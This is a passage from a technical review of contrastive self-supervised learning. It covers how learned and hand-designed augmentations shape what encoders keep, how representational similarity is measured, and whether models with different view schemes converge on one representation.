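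These findings make it harder to predict from a view scheme which factors an encoder will keep. A digit that the generator sometimes alters is style, so the block-identifiability theorem predicts that an ideal encoder would discard it. The findings may depart from this prediction partly because Tamkin and colleagues tested a layer below the network's output, where style often survives. The digit also helps to match pairs in which it is readable in both views. How often an edit destroys a factor can therefore affect whether a real learner keeps it.

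### Limits on the generator as design choices

Designers still influence learned views by setting limits on what the generator can change. On CIFAR-10, Viewmaker's budget was an average change of 0.05 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The generator could change every value by 0.05 or a twentieth of the values by the full range, so it could erase a small symbol but not a large object. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the budget indirectly sets how often each feature drops out.

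Tests on speech show the effect of changing the budget. All the encoders below trained on the same 100 hours of recordings.

| Accuracy (%) | Waveform edits | Spectrogram edits | Viewmaker, budget 0.05 | Viewmaker, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken digits | 31.7 | 63.9 | 93.3 | 87.9 |
| Identifying the speaker | 97.1 | 91.6 | 88.3 | 84.0 |
| Recognising the location in a command | 59.7 | 63.3 | 66.5 | 68.3 |

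Viewmaker's encoders were much better at recognising digits than those trained with hand-designed edits, but worse at identifying speakers. Doubling the perturbation budget lowered both scores and slightly raised the score for locations. Viewmaker adds values to pixels within this budget, so it cannot crop and enlarge an image. A designer who wants to remove position information may need to add crops by hand.

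In ADIOS, the limits are the number of masks and a penalty that stops any mask from covering everything or nothing. For a mask that covers a share $a$ of the image, the penalty is $1/\sin(\pi a)$. The masks' shares must add up to 1, so the total penalty is lowest when they are equal. This favours masks that each cover a quarter of the image when there are four, and a sixth when there are six. Mask size influences which factors connect the visible and hidden parts, so the number of masks may affect what the encoder learns.

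### Searching for edits and generating new images

Reed, Metzger and colleagues (2020), in *SelfAugment*, search for a good combination of familiar edits instead of training a generator. They score each encoder by how well a linear classifier can predict an image's rotation from its representation, much as Xiao and colleagues did. This needs no labels, and it ranked encoders much as labelled tests did, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 on three datasets. The search has four steps:

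1. Train MoCo briefly with each edit on its own, and choose the edit with the best rotation score.
2. Train MoCo with that edit on part of the data, freeze the encoder and fit a rotation classifier.
3. Search for combinations, strengths and frequencies of edits that keep rotation easy to predict but make contrastive matching hard.
4. Merge the best combinations and train a new encoder with them on all the data.

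On ImageNet, the resulting encoder reached 64.4% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for the standard edits of MoCo v2. Searching for a low rotation error alone gave 57.4%. The designer's choices include the rotation test and the list of edits, which contains rotations, shears and colour changes. The test favours encoders that represent which way is up, and Reed and colleagues acknowledge that it would not work for images that look the same when rotated.

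Image generators can make changes that no fixed list of edits contains. In *Can Generative Models Improve Self-Supervised Representation Learning?*, Ayromlou, Khazaie and colleagues (2024) gave the image generator Stable Diffusion a CLIP representation of each ImageNet picture and used it to make ten variations of that picture. During contrastive training, they replaced the original with a variation in half of the views, then applied the standard edits. They kept the generator fixed throughout.

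For SimCLR, combining generated variations with the standard edits raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.8% to 68.1%, while the variations alone gave 63.8%. Accuracy also rose with four other self-supervised methods. The factors that views share here depend on what CLIP represents and what Stable Diffusion reproduces. For example, if CLIP didn't represent an object's exact position, the variations could place the object elsewhere, and position would become style.

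### Whether learners with separate generators would agree

Ayromlou and colleagues compared two SimCLR encoders trained from different starting weights with generated variations. Their published distances correspond to a CKA of about 0.6 between the two encoders and less than 0.05 between either encoder and CLIP. Both encoders used the same fixed image generator, so the result does not show how similar they would be if each had learned its views separately. The encoders may still have inherited some of CLIP's factors despite the low score, because CKA can be low even when two models represent the same information.

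None of the work on InfoMin, Viewmaker, ADIOS or SelfAugment seems to test separately learned generators directly. The closest evidence is that Tian and colleagues saw large variation between runs of their unsupervised generator. This suggests that agreement is not automatic, although they did not compare the encoders' representations.

Learned view generators could make encoders agree less or more about which factors to keep. If one generator consistently removed hue and another removed position, their encoders would differ as the colour learner and the crop learner do. If both generators kept changing their views to remove whatever the encoders relied on, each encoder might learn most of the available factors, and the two would agree more. An experiment could test this by training several generators with the same budget on rendered images with known factors, then checking which factors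 each encoder keeps. Training several encoders with one frozen generator would show how much of the disagreement comes from the encoders' own training.

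## Measuring what two trained models share

Predictions from view schemes about which factors two models share can fail because of feature suppression, leftover style or architecture, so researchers have to check them against the trained models. The most informative check tests each latent factor separately, but this requires data with recorded factors, such as rendered images. For ordinary photographs, researchers usually compare how the two models arrange the same images, which gives a single score that many causes can raise or lower.

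### When the factors are known

With recorded factors, the check has five steps:

1. Run both models on the same images and save the outputs of a stated layer.
2. For each factor, fit a linear probe and a nonlinear probe to each model's outputs, using part of the images.
3. Score the probes on the remaining images.
4. Compare each score with what the model's content factors alone would predict.
5. Fit a nonlinear regression from each model's representation to the other's, and score both on unseen images.

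A linear probe predicts the factor from a weighted sum of the model's outputs, while a nonlinear probe can be a small network. If only the nonlinear probe recovers hue, the model has kept hue in a curved or mixed form. If both probes fail, hue may be absent, or the probes may have had too few examples. Step 4 guards against mistaking a correlated factor for a retained one, as when species predicts fur colour. Step 5 can reveal shared information that the list of factors doesn't cover.

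In the running example, suppose the factors are independent and each learner has one output per factor, all with variance 1. The regression in either direction should then reach an average $R^2$ of 0.5, because it predicts the shape output perfectly and the other output not at all.

### When the factors are unknown

When the latent factors are not recorded, researchers choose a measure of similarity between representations. Each measure ignores some differences, treating them as changes of notation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about representations is incomplete until it specifies which differences it ignores.

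In the formulas below, the rows of the matrices $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' outputs for the same $n$ images.

**Linear CKA** compares similarities between pairs of images. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, define it through the tables of dot products $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KHKH)\,\operatorname{tr}(LHLH)}},$$

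where $H$ subtracts averages. The score is high if pairs of images that are similar for one model are also similar for the other.

**Mutual kNN** looks only at each image's closest neighbours. If $N_k(i)$ and $N'_k(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $i$ in the two models, then

$$\text{mutual kNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k(i) \cap N'_k(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k = 10$ and 1,000 images, unrelated models would score about 0.01, so a score of 0.2 is far above chance. The chance level depends on the number of images, which makes studies harder to compare.

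**Procrustes distance** rotates one centred representation onto the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap:

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{Q}\, \lVert HX - HYQ \rVert,$$

where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, use a related distance. They first scale both representations to the same overall size, then express the gap as an angle. If the colour learner outputs shape and position, and the crop learner outputs shape and hue, all independent and with equal variance, the angle is 60°. It would be 0° if they kept the same factors in the same form, and 90° if they had nothing in common.

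**Model stitching** joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connecting layer. If the combined network performs nearly as well as the second network, the second network's later layers can use the first network's features. Stitching therefore measures compatibility rather than similarity. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) makes this distinction.

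The table also includes two measures that ignore more kinds of difference. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sums of each model's outputs that correlate most strongly with each other.

| Measure | What it ignores | Claim it suits | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | Rotations, reflections and shifts; overall scale only after rescaling | One representation is a rigid copy of the other | Equal information with unequal emphasis looks like disagreement |
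| Linear CKA | Rotations, reflections, shifts and overall scale | The models arrange images alike overall | Faint factors hardly count |
| Mutual kNN | The same, plus any distortion that preserves neighbours | The models agree on which images are most alike | Arrangement beyond the nearest neighbours |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | The models hold the same linearly readable information | Meaningless with too few images |
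| Stitching | Whatever the connecting layer can undo | One network can use the other's features | Factors the stitched network's task does not need |
| Nonlinear regression, both ways | Any invertible map it can learn | Each representation determines the other | Needs many images, and counts faint traces in full |

Block-identifiability determines the content only up to an invertible function, so only the last row matches the theorem's claim of full agreement. CKA and Procrustes distance are better suited to testing the stronger claim that the factors are also similarly prominent in both models.

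Measures that ignore more differences can also overstate agreement. Yao and colleagues cite a result from Kornblith and colleagues that measures that ignore every invertible linear map cannot distinguish two representations if both matrices have full rank and at least as many dimensions as there are images. With 2,048 outputs and 1,000 images, a random network could therefore appear to agree perfectly with a trained one.

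Preparing the data can also cause the measurement to miss factors. For representations with more than 1,000 dimensions, He and colleagues kept only the 1,000 directions with the most variance, which preserved at least 75% of the total. This keeps the computation manageable, but it could discard a factor that accounts for little of a model's variance.

None of these scores identifies the shared factors. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) address this in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* with sparse autoencoders, which describe each representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They distinguish translation, in which one model's representation can be computed from the other's, from concept consistency, in which individual features match one to one. In their experiments, training for either property did not reliably produce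 the other. Successful translation between two models is therefore weak evidence that their individual features match.

### Testing for shared invariances

Two models share an invariance if the same change to an image leaves both models' outputs unchanged. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) explain that ordinary similarity scores such as CKA cannot measure this because they compare two models' outputs on a fixed set of images, whereas testing an invariance requires changing the images. One model can also share all of another's invariances without the reverse being true. For example, a network that gives every image the same output is invariant to all changes, including any that alter another network's output.

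Their test, called STIR, works as follows:

1. Choose a reference model $m_1$, a target model $m_2$ and a set of images $X$.
2. For each image, start from random pixels and adjust them until $m_1$ represents the result almost exactly as it represents the original. Call the new images $X'$.
3. Give both sets to $m_2$ and compute the linear CKA between $m_2(X)$ and $m_2(X')$.
4. Repeat with new sets of images and average the scores.

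A high score means that the target model also treats the two sets alike. Nanda and colleagues applied the test to pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Some classifiers had standard training, and others had adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to mislead the network.

| Pair of networks | CKA | STIR in the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, different seeds | 0.967 | 0.61 and 0.56 |
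| Adversarial training, different seeds | 0.937 | 0.93 and 0.94 |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.51 and 0.41 |

The two standard networks arranged ordinary images almost identically but differed considerably in which image changes left their representations unaffected. When Nanda and colleagues chose the new images to separate the two models as much as possible, STIR fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the adversarially trained pair. STIR therefore depends heavily on how one picks images that the reference model cannot distinguish.

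The colour learner, used as the reference, should give an image and a recoloured copy the same representation. The crop learner should give them different representations, because hue is part of the content it learns. A low STIR score for the crop learner could reflect this difference, but if the images used to compute the score are made by adjusting random pixels, they may look nothing like photographs. The score could then result from patterns that are absent from both learners' usual inputs.

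Recolouring ordinary images and measuring how far each model's representation moves is simpler than using STIR, but it tests only the edits someone thought to try. STIR can also find unexpected invariances.

### Two baselines

A similarity score between two trained models means little unless researchers also know the score for two runs of the same training recipe and the score for two untrained networks.

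The first baseline comes from training each model several times with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data. The standard networks in Nanda and colleagues' experiment had a CKA of 0.967 across seeds. A CKA of 0.90 between two view schemes would therefore be well below the agreement between reruns, although it sounds high. The STIR baseline was only about 0.6, so a STIR score of 0.55 between view schemes would be close to the agreement between reruns.

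The second baseline uses untrained networks with the same architecture. A network with random weights often gives similar outputs for images with similar pixels, so it may partly resemble a trained network. It can also retain some information about factors, as the untrained network did in Chen, Luo and Li's two-digit experiment. A probe score slightly above chance is therefore not evidence of learning.

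Suppose two networks trained with different view schemes have a CKA of 0.6. If two runs of the same scheme score 0.9, and a trained and an untrained network score 0.3, the cross-scheme score is halfway between the baselines. Both baselines should use the same layer and images as the main comparison. Each scheme needs several seeds, because a single pair of runs cannot separate the effect of the views from chance.

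### Experiments that vary augmentation

The most direct measurement of how augmentation changes representations comes from He and colleagues. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations and compared the classifiers on 10,000 unedited test images, using the angle described above.

In one experiment, they added noise of strength $s$ to a square patch of each training image. They then compared two distances:

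- the augmentation distance, between a network trained without noise and a network trained with it from the same seed;
- the seed distance, between networks trained with the same noise from different seeds.

For both a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, augmentation with weak noise changed the representation about as much as a new seed did. Above around $s = 0.2$, augmentation changed it more. Weak augmentation can therefore have an effect no larger than ordinary variation between runs, even though under the block-identifiability theorem a factor counts as style however little it changes.

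He and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks with eight kinds of augmentation, including rotation, colour jitter and cropping, each at four strengths. They measured the direction in which each kind moved the representation away from that of a network trained without augmentation. The average angles between these directions ranged from about 60° to 81°, so different augmentations changed the representation in different ways. There was some clustering among related augmentations, such as geometric or colour changes. Averaging two networks' predictions also tended to improve accuracy more when the angle between their augmentations was larger, which suggests that the measured differences affect the networks' behaviour.

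An angle below 90° is weak evidence that two augmentations have a common effect. He et al. suggest that the angles may also show some similarity between augmentations, because random directions in such a large space would be almost exactly 90° apart. But all the directions start from the same unaugmented network, and in flat space, three networks at equal distances from each other form a triangle with angles of 60°, even if the causes of their differences are unrelated.

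These networks were mainly supervised classifiers, so the labels determined which distinctions they needed to preserve, whatever the augmentation. A self-supervised learner has no labels, so augmentation might change its representation more. The distances also do not show which factors a network gained or lost.

Other similarity measures may respond to augmentation differently. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) test this in *ReSi*, a benchmark for 24 such measures. They train groups of classifiers with different amounts of augmentation, using five seeds per group, and compare all of them on unedited test data. A good measure should rate networks in the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. In another test, they plant artificial clues to the labels in the training data and check whether a measure can separate networks that rely on the clues to different degrees.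 This second test is closer to the question of which factors two models share, though both tests again use classifiers.

Grigg and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with either SimCLR, a self-supervised method, or class labels, using three seeds for each. The two kinds of network had similar representations through most of their depth, but these diverged rapidly in the last few layers. There, SimCLR's representations became increasingly invariant to its augmentations, while the supervised ones moved towards the class labels. Linear probes still predicted the classes better at deeper layers in both kinds of network.

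The conclusion therefore depends on which layer is compared, as it does when a projector removes style that the encoder keeps. Comparing middle layers would suggest that training method hardly matters, while comparing final layers would suggest that it matters a lot. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of views, because the supervised networks used weaker augmentations and a different objective.

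Ciernik and colleagues compared 64 models on 23 image datasets. They computed the CKA between every pair of models on each dataset, then tested whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. The correlation of these pairwise similarities between datasets averaged 0.756. Agreement on ImageNet is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to agreement on medical images or photographs of aircraft, which were among the least consistent datasets.

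The consistency of relative similarities across datasets depended more on training objective than on architecture or model size. It was highest among self-supervised models, while image-text models were the most similar to one another. A consistent similarity can still be low, as when two models have a CKA of 0.2 on every dataset. On ImageNet, many pairs of models had high accuracy but low similarity.

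Ciernik and colleagues did not group the models by augmentation, and their groups differed in several ways. Only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets. The training objective and the type of view are also often linked, because image-text models use captions as views while many self-supervised models use edited images. The high similarity among image-text models could therefore come from the objective, the captions or the amount of data.

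Morningstar, Bijamov and colleagues (2024), in *Augmentations vs Algorithms*, varied augmentation separately from the training method. They trained six self-supervised methods on ImageNet with five augmentation schemes, using five seeds for each combination. Three of the schemes appear below. One scheme, multi-crop, adds several more crops of each image.

| Method | Crops only (%) | SimCLR's edits (%) | Multi-crop (%) |
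|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 43.6 | 68.7 | 71.2 |
| BYOL | 65.8 | 71.5 | 74.3 |
| MoCo v2 | 63.2 | 70.8 | 74.1 |
| SwAV | 21.4 | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| DINO | 49.8 | 62.4 | 78.0 |
| MoCo v3 | 65.1 | 74.2 | 75.9 |

The accuracy gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 44 percentage points with crops alone to 7 with multi-crop. Rich augmentation seems to make accuracy depend less on the method, much as Saunshi and colleagues found for architecture. But two models with 74% accuracy could still differ in whether they keep information about hue or position.

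### Training at scale with few hand-designed edits

The strongest evidence against the importance of augmentation comes from Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained DINOv2, a leading self-supervised method, on datasets of about 1 million to 140 million images. They compared four view schemes, all of which also masked parts of the images:

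- Original used random crops, resizing, flips, blur and colour edits, chosen separately for each view.
- Shared used the same edits but, apart from cropping and resizing, applied them identically to every view of an image.
- Crop and resize used only random crops enlarged or shrunk by varying amounts.
- Crop used random crops without any random change of scale.

The ImageNet accuracies below come from large vision transformers trained on the largest dataset, and the traffic-sign accuracies come from those trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet. To measure invariance, Moutakanni and colleagues made 16 edited copies of each of 100 images and averaged the cosine similarity between representations of copies of the same image.

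| View scheme | ImageNet (%) | Traffic signs (%) | Similarity of edited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 80.3 | 0.69 |
| Shared | 84.0 | 78.9 | 0.64 |
| Crop and resize | 83.5 | 76.3 | 0.58 |
| Crop | 83.4 | 85.1 | 0.56 |

On ImageNet, removing every hand-designed edit except cropping lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. The gap between Original and Shared shrank as the training data grew, from 1.3 points to 1.0 and then 0.4. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mainly by enlarging the dataset, and that the invariances they enforce are secondary. They attribute earlier failures partly to small datasets and poorly matched training settings. On the original ImageNet, better settings raised the accuracy of the crop-and-resize scheme from 49.6% to 78.7%.

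These results suggest that self-supervised learners can learn useful features without hand-designed augmentations, and that training on crops without colour distortion does not always lead a learner to match colours instead of recognising objects. Accuracy also depended less on augmentations as the data grew, which is what one would expect if the structure of the world determines what good learners find.

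However, even the Crop scheme holds some factors fixed while varying others. It resizes every image to 256 by 256 pixels, then cuts out squares 224 or 98 pixels wide, which cover about 77% and 15% of the image. An object's position in the frame and the visible part of the scene therefore vary between views. If the object stays in view, its hue, its apparent size and the direction it faces are the same in both crops, although all three are style under the Original scheme.

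Masking adds a prediction task that also rewards the model for keeping an image's lighting and colours, because these connect the visible and hidden patches. The Crop scheme, which omits both masking and this task, still reached 82.1%, compared with 84.0% for Original, so crops alone were enough for good accuracy.

Based on their content sets, the Crop model should keep more information about hue, scale and facing direction than the Original model. The invariance scores fit this prediction, since edited copies were less alike for the Crop model. Scores on other tasks also suggest that the models differ. Crop scored 4.8 points higher than Original on traffic signs but 3.2 points lower on logos, although their ImageNet accuracy was similar.

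The Shared scheme fits less well. It applies the same colour edits to both images in a pair, so colour remains content, as in the crop-and-resize scheme. Yet its model was more invariant than the crop-and-resize model (0.64 against 0.58). Training on many edited images may make a model less sensitive to the edits even when the loss does not require it.

The results also leave open whether representations converge with scale. Moutakanni and colleagues did not compare the models' representations with one another, and they published only one set of invariance scores, so we cannot tell whether the differences in invariance shrink with more data. Augmentation still affected accuracy in the largest transformer, where the gap between Original and the best scheme without hand-designed edits was 1.5 points, up from 0.6 in the smallest.

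### An experiment that changes only the views

A decisive experiment would compare the representations of self-supervised models that differ only in how they create views. Von Kügelgen and colleagues ran similar experiments on rendered images, but they did not compare the encoders directly or test whether differences shrink with scale.

One could build such an experiment around four view schemes:

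| Scheme | Changes within a pair | Content in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Small hue shifts in every pair | Shape and position |
| B | A completely new hue in one pair out of ten | Shape and position |
| C | New positions | Shape and hue |
| D | New positions and hues | Shape |

All models would use the same images, architecture, loss and amount of training. Five seeds for each of the four schemes would give 20 encoders and 190 pairs to compare. The 40 pairs with the same scheme would provide the seed baseline, and untrained copies of the network would provide the other baseline.

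For each pair of models, researchers would probe every factor, fit translations in both directions and test shared invariances, before and after the projector. They would also report CKA and mutual kNN to see how well these common measures track the factors. Changing the latent factors directly and re-rendering the images would avoid the side effects of pixel edits.

If content sets decide what models share, A and B should agree almost as closely as two runs of A do, even though their edits differ. A and C should share only shape. We should be able to translate from A to D but not back, because D discards position. If A and B disagreed as much as A and C, the strength and frequency of edits would matter more than the theorem suggests.

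Repeating the experiment with more data and larger models would test the rival account. If that account is right, the differences between A and C should shrink towards the seed baseline. If the differences persisted while accuracy rose under both schemes, the models would be improving without coming to share the same factors. Researchers could make the same comparison with photographs, using the four schemes and three datasets of Moutakanni and colleagues, but they would have to infer the factors from edits and task performance.

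## Judging the claim that contrastive learners converge on one representation

If the structure of the world decides what good learners represent, models with different view schemes should become more alike as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that neural networks in general already converge in this way, across architectures, training objectives and kinds of data. It supports the claim with measurements of trained models and a mathematical argument about contrastive learners in an idealised world. That argument's weak point, when applied to view schemes, is an assumption about how positive pairs arise.

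### From co-occurrence to a common kernel

A kernel is the table of similarities that a representation assigns to pairs of inputs, here the inner products of their representations. Huh and colleagues argue in five steps that contrastive learners with different sensors arrive at the same kernel:

1. The world is a sequence of discrete events, $z_1, \ldots, z_T$, which follow some unknown distribution.
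2. A sensor turns each event into an observation, such as a photograph or a caption. The observation function is one-to-one and involves no randomness, so different events always give different observations.
3. Two observations form a positive pair if their events lie within a fixed time window. The frequencies of such pairs make up the co-occurrence distribution $P_{\text{co}}(a, b)$.
4. A contrastive learner receives some pairs from this distribution and some pairs of independent observations, and learns to tell them apart. At the optimum, its kernel equals the PMI kernel plus a constant.
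5. One-to-one functions preserve probabilities, so photographs, captions and the events themselves all have the same PMI kernel.

The fourth step follows from Bayes' rule. If a share $\pi$ of the training pairs are positive, the log odds that a given pair is positive are

$$\log \frac{\pi\, P_{\text{co}}(a,b)}{(1-\pi)\,P(a)P(b)} = K_{\text{PMI}}(a,b) + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}, \qquad K_{\text{PMI}}(a,b) = \log \frac{P_{\text{co}}(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}.$$

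The best possible classifier outputs exactly these log odds. The learner outputs the inner product of the two representations, so this product must equal the PMI plus a constant. Huh and colleagues show that InfoNCE leads to the same kernel.

For example, suppose events with a cup and events with a saucer occur together eight times as often as chance predicts. The PMI is then $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ for both the photographs and the captions. An image learner and a text learner would give the two events the same similarity, apart from the constant. After centring, their kernels would be identical and their CKA would be 1.

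Huh and colleagues illustrate the idea with colour. They counted how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 photographs, then arranged the colours in three dimensions so that colours with high PMI lay close together. The arrangement roughly matched a standard map of human colour perception, and so did arrangements of 20 colour words from two language models.

### Three reasons for convergence and their limits

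Real models do not reach the ideal optimum. Huh and colleagues give three reasons why they should still approach a common representation as they grow:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations can serve a large number of tasks than a small number, so training on more data and more tasks leaves fewer candidates.
- **Capacity.** If a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to be able to express it and to find it.
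- **Simplicity.** Deep networks favour simple solutions among those that fit the data, and Huh and colleagues expect this preference to strengthen with size.

The capacity argument requires the learners to have similar optima. A larger learner trained with colour distortion should come closer to an optimum that omits hue, while a larger one trained with crops should come closer to an optimum that includes it, so increasing capacity could make them less alike. A preference for simplicity does not support convergence either, because it applies only among representations that fit the same training pairs. The argument from many tasks is more persuasive, since someone who wants a general-purpose model will tend to avoid views that destroy widely useful factors. But a contrastive loss trains a learner only on the tasks its pairs define, and training with colour distortion never rewards a learner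 for telling hues apart.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof holds only for one-to-one observations. Many observations don't meet this condition, since touch reveals an object's shape but not its colour, and no photograph conveys a belief in free speech. For such cases they suggest a weaker claim, that agreement between models is limited by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity.

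Researchers had a language model shorten very detailed captions of photographs to several lengths. They then compared language models' representations of the captions with vision models' representations of the photographs. Alignment rose with caption length, as expected if a caption can support agreement only about the factors it mentions.

They also doubt that the trend extends to every field, since robotics has no standard representation yet and special-purpose systems may do better with shortcuts. Another limit is that researchers' shared preferences and hardware may themselves make models alike.

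### The assumption of a common pairing rule

The third step of the proof assumes that every learner has the same time window, and therefore the same co-occurrence distribution. Huh and colleagues include SimCLR among the learners their analysis covers, but SimCLR's positive pairs come from augmentations of an image rather than from events close together in time. Its co-occurrence distribution depends on crop sizes and colour settings. Two SimCLR models with different augmentations therefore have different target PMI kernels, even if they train on the same photographs. The same is true of two video learners with different time windows.

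Four equally common objects show how large the difference can be: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. One learner's scheme pairs objects by colour. In 90% of pairs, the partner is drawn at random from the two objects of the same colour, including the original object, and in the other 10% it is drawn at random from all four. Each object of the same colour is then the partner with probability $0.9/2 + 0.1/4 = 0.475$, and each object of the other colour with probability 0.025. Random pairing would make each probability 0.25, so the PMI is $\ln 1.9 \approx 0.64$ within a colour and $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$ across colours. A second learner's scheme pairs objects by shape in the same way.

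| Relation between two objects | PMI, pairs by colour | PMI, pairs by shape | PMI, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same object | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Same colour, different shape | 0.64 | −2.30 | 0.00 |
| Same shape, different colour | −2.30 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Different colour and shape | −2.30 | −2.30 | −2.30 |

When pairing is by colour, a single output of $+1.21$ for red and $-1.21$ for blue reproduces the PMI kernel up to a constant, and when pairing is by shape, the single output separates squares from circles. Both learners reach the optimum that Huh and colleagues describe, in the same world, but their centred kernels have a CKA of 0 because colour and shape are uncorrelated across the four objects.

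### Why mixed pairs favour convergence

The last column of the table describes a third learner, which receives equal numbers of both kinds of pair. Its PMI is highest for identical objects, lower for objects that share one attribute and lowest for objects that share none, so it reflects colour and shape equally.

An inner-product kernel cannot match this column exactly. If we add the representations of the red square and the blue circle and subtract those of the other two objects, the column's values give the result a squared length of about $-6.6$, but a squared length cannot be negative. The proof of Huh and colleagues requires the world to be smooth enough to rule out such cases. Here, the best kernel InfoNCE can reach with unlimited negatives has the values 0.97, 0 and −0.97. This kernel needs two outputs of equal size, one for colour and one for shape.

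The block-identifiability theorem leads to a different verdict. Pairs by colour sometimes differ in shape and pairs by shape sometimes differ in colour, so the mixed scheme leaves no content. Removing the random pairs would not change this. The theorem depends on whether a factor ever changes within a pair, whereas the PMI kernel depends on how often it does. In the mixed scheme, the two objects have the same colour in 72.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance, so colour still helps the learner find the right partner.

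This helps the case for convergence, because two schemes now only need to leave the same factors more alike within pairs than chance would, rather than hold them fixed. Suppose one learner draws 70% of its non-random pairs by colour and 30% by shape, and another does the reverse. Both keep both attributes but emphasise them differently.

| First learner's pairs | Second learner's pairs | CKA | Exact translation |
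|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | Shape only | 0.00 | Neither way |
| Half colour, half shape | Colour only | 0.71 | From first to second |
| 70% colour, 30% shape | 30% colour, 70% shape | 0.66 | Both ways |

The last row has a lower CKA than the middle row, even though only the learners in the last row contain the same information as each other. If real training pairs come from a broad mixture of sources, models could converge on the same information without encoding it with the same geometry.

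Two things can prevent this kind of convergence. A model with too few outputs can't represent every factor, so with one output each, the learners in the last row would probably keep colour and shape respectively. Training may also lose the more variable factors even when there are enough outputs, as Rusak and colleagues found for ordinary InfoNCE. If a scheme replaces hue completely at random in every pair, hue contributes nothing to the PMI, however large the model is.

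### The identifiability case for agreement

Identifiability theory offers a separate reason to expect agreement. Reizinger and colleagues cite a result by Roeder and colleagues, published in 2021, that two trained models can have the same representation up to a linear map. The argument applies to models that choose among answers $y$ to an input $x$ with probabilities

$$p(y \mid x) \propto e^{f(x)\cdot w(y)},$$

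where $f(x)$ is the representation and $w(y)$ is a vector for each answer. Classifiers, language models that predict the next word and InfoNCE learners all have this form. For InfoNCE, the answers are the candidate partners.

Suppose a second model, with $f'$ and $w'$, gives the same probabilities. Comparing any answer $y$ with a reference answer $y_0$ then gives

$$f(x)\cdot\big(w(y)-w(y_0)\big) = f'(x)\cdot\big(w'(y)-w'(y_0)\big).$$

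If the answers are diverse enough for these difference vectors to span the representation space in both models, solving the equations for $f(x)$ gives $f(x) = A f'(x)$, with the same invertible matrix $A$ for every input. Regression from one model to the other would therefore fit perfectly. CKA could still be low, because $A$ can stretch some directions and shrink others.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) is a later extension to ordinary classification. It shows that, under a simple model of how labelled data arise, training with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, recovers the latent factors up to a linear map. Reizinger and colleagues think this helps explain why Huh and colleagues saw similar representations across many objectives, since those objectives were versions of cross-entropy.

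The extension could cover models with different labels, because two models that both recover all the latent factors must agree. But the proof that models with matching probabilities agree applies only to models trained on the same distribution, as does the PMI argument. The colour and shape learners use the same form of loss, but they fit different probabilities and no linear map connects their representations.

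Even a common distribution does not guarantee a common geometry if the losses differ. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, compared InfoNCE with the spectral contrastive loss in a model with finitely many inputs, where both learners receive pairs from the same distribution. InfoNCE learns the logarithm of how much more often two inputs occur together than chance predicts, while the spectral loss learns the ratio itself. In the limit of unlimited data, a squared distance $D$ in the InfoNCE representation becomes

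$$2\big(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\big)$$

in the spectral one, where $t$ is a temperature. For $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73. The order of the distances is the same, so the learners have the same nearest neighbours, but a fourfold difference shrinks to about twofold and CKA stays below 1.

This agreement on order can require a lot of data. In simulations, Shi and colleagues checked whether learners using the two losses ranked all the distances among eight inputs in the same order. None of 96 pairs did with up to about 270 million examples, but 94 did with about 17 billion. The theorem describes exact minimisers, and experiments with trained networks contradicted several of the paper's predictions.

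### The original measurements

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by mutual kNN, using the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs. Models that did well on more of 19 recognition tasks were more aligned with one another than weaker models were. However, 60 of the 78 were contrastively trained ResNets that differed mainly in their training images, many of them synthetic, so the comparison did not test different view schemes.

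Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, but the highest alignment score was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also report that CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality.

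CLIP, which learns from captioned images, aligned better with language models than the other vision models did. Its alignment fell after further training to classify ImageNet images. One would expect both results if views and labels influence which factors a model shares with language models.

### Calibration and larger evaluation sets

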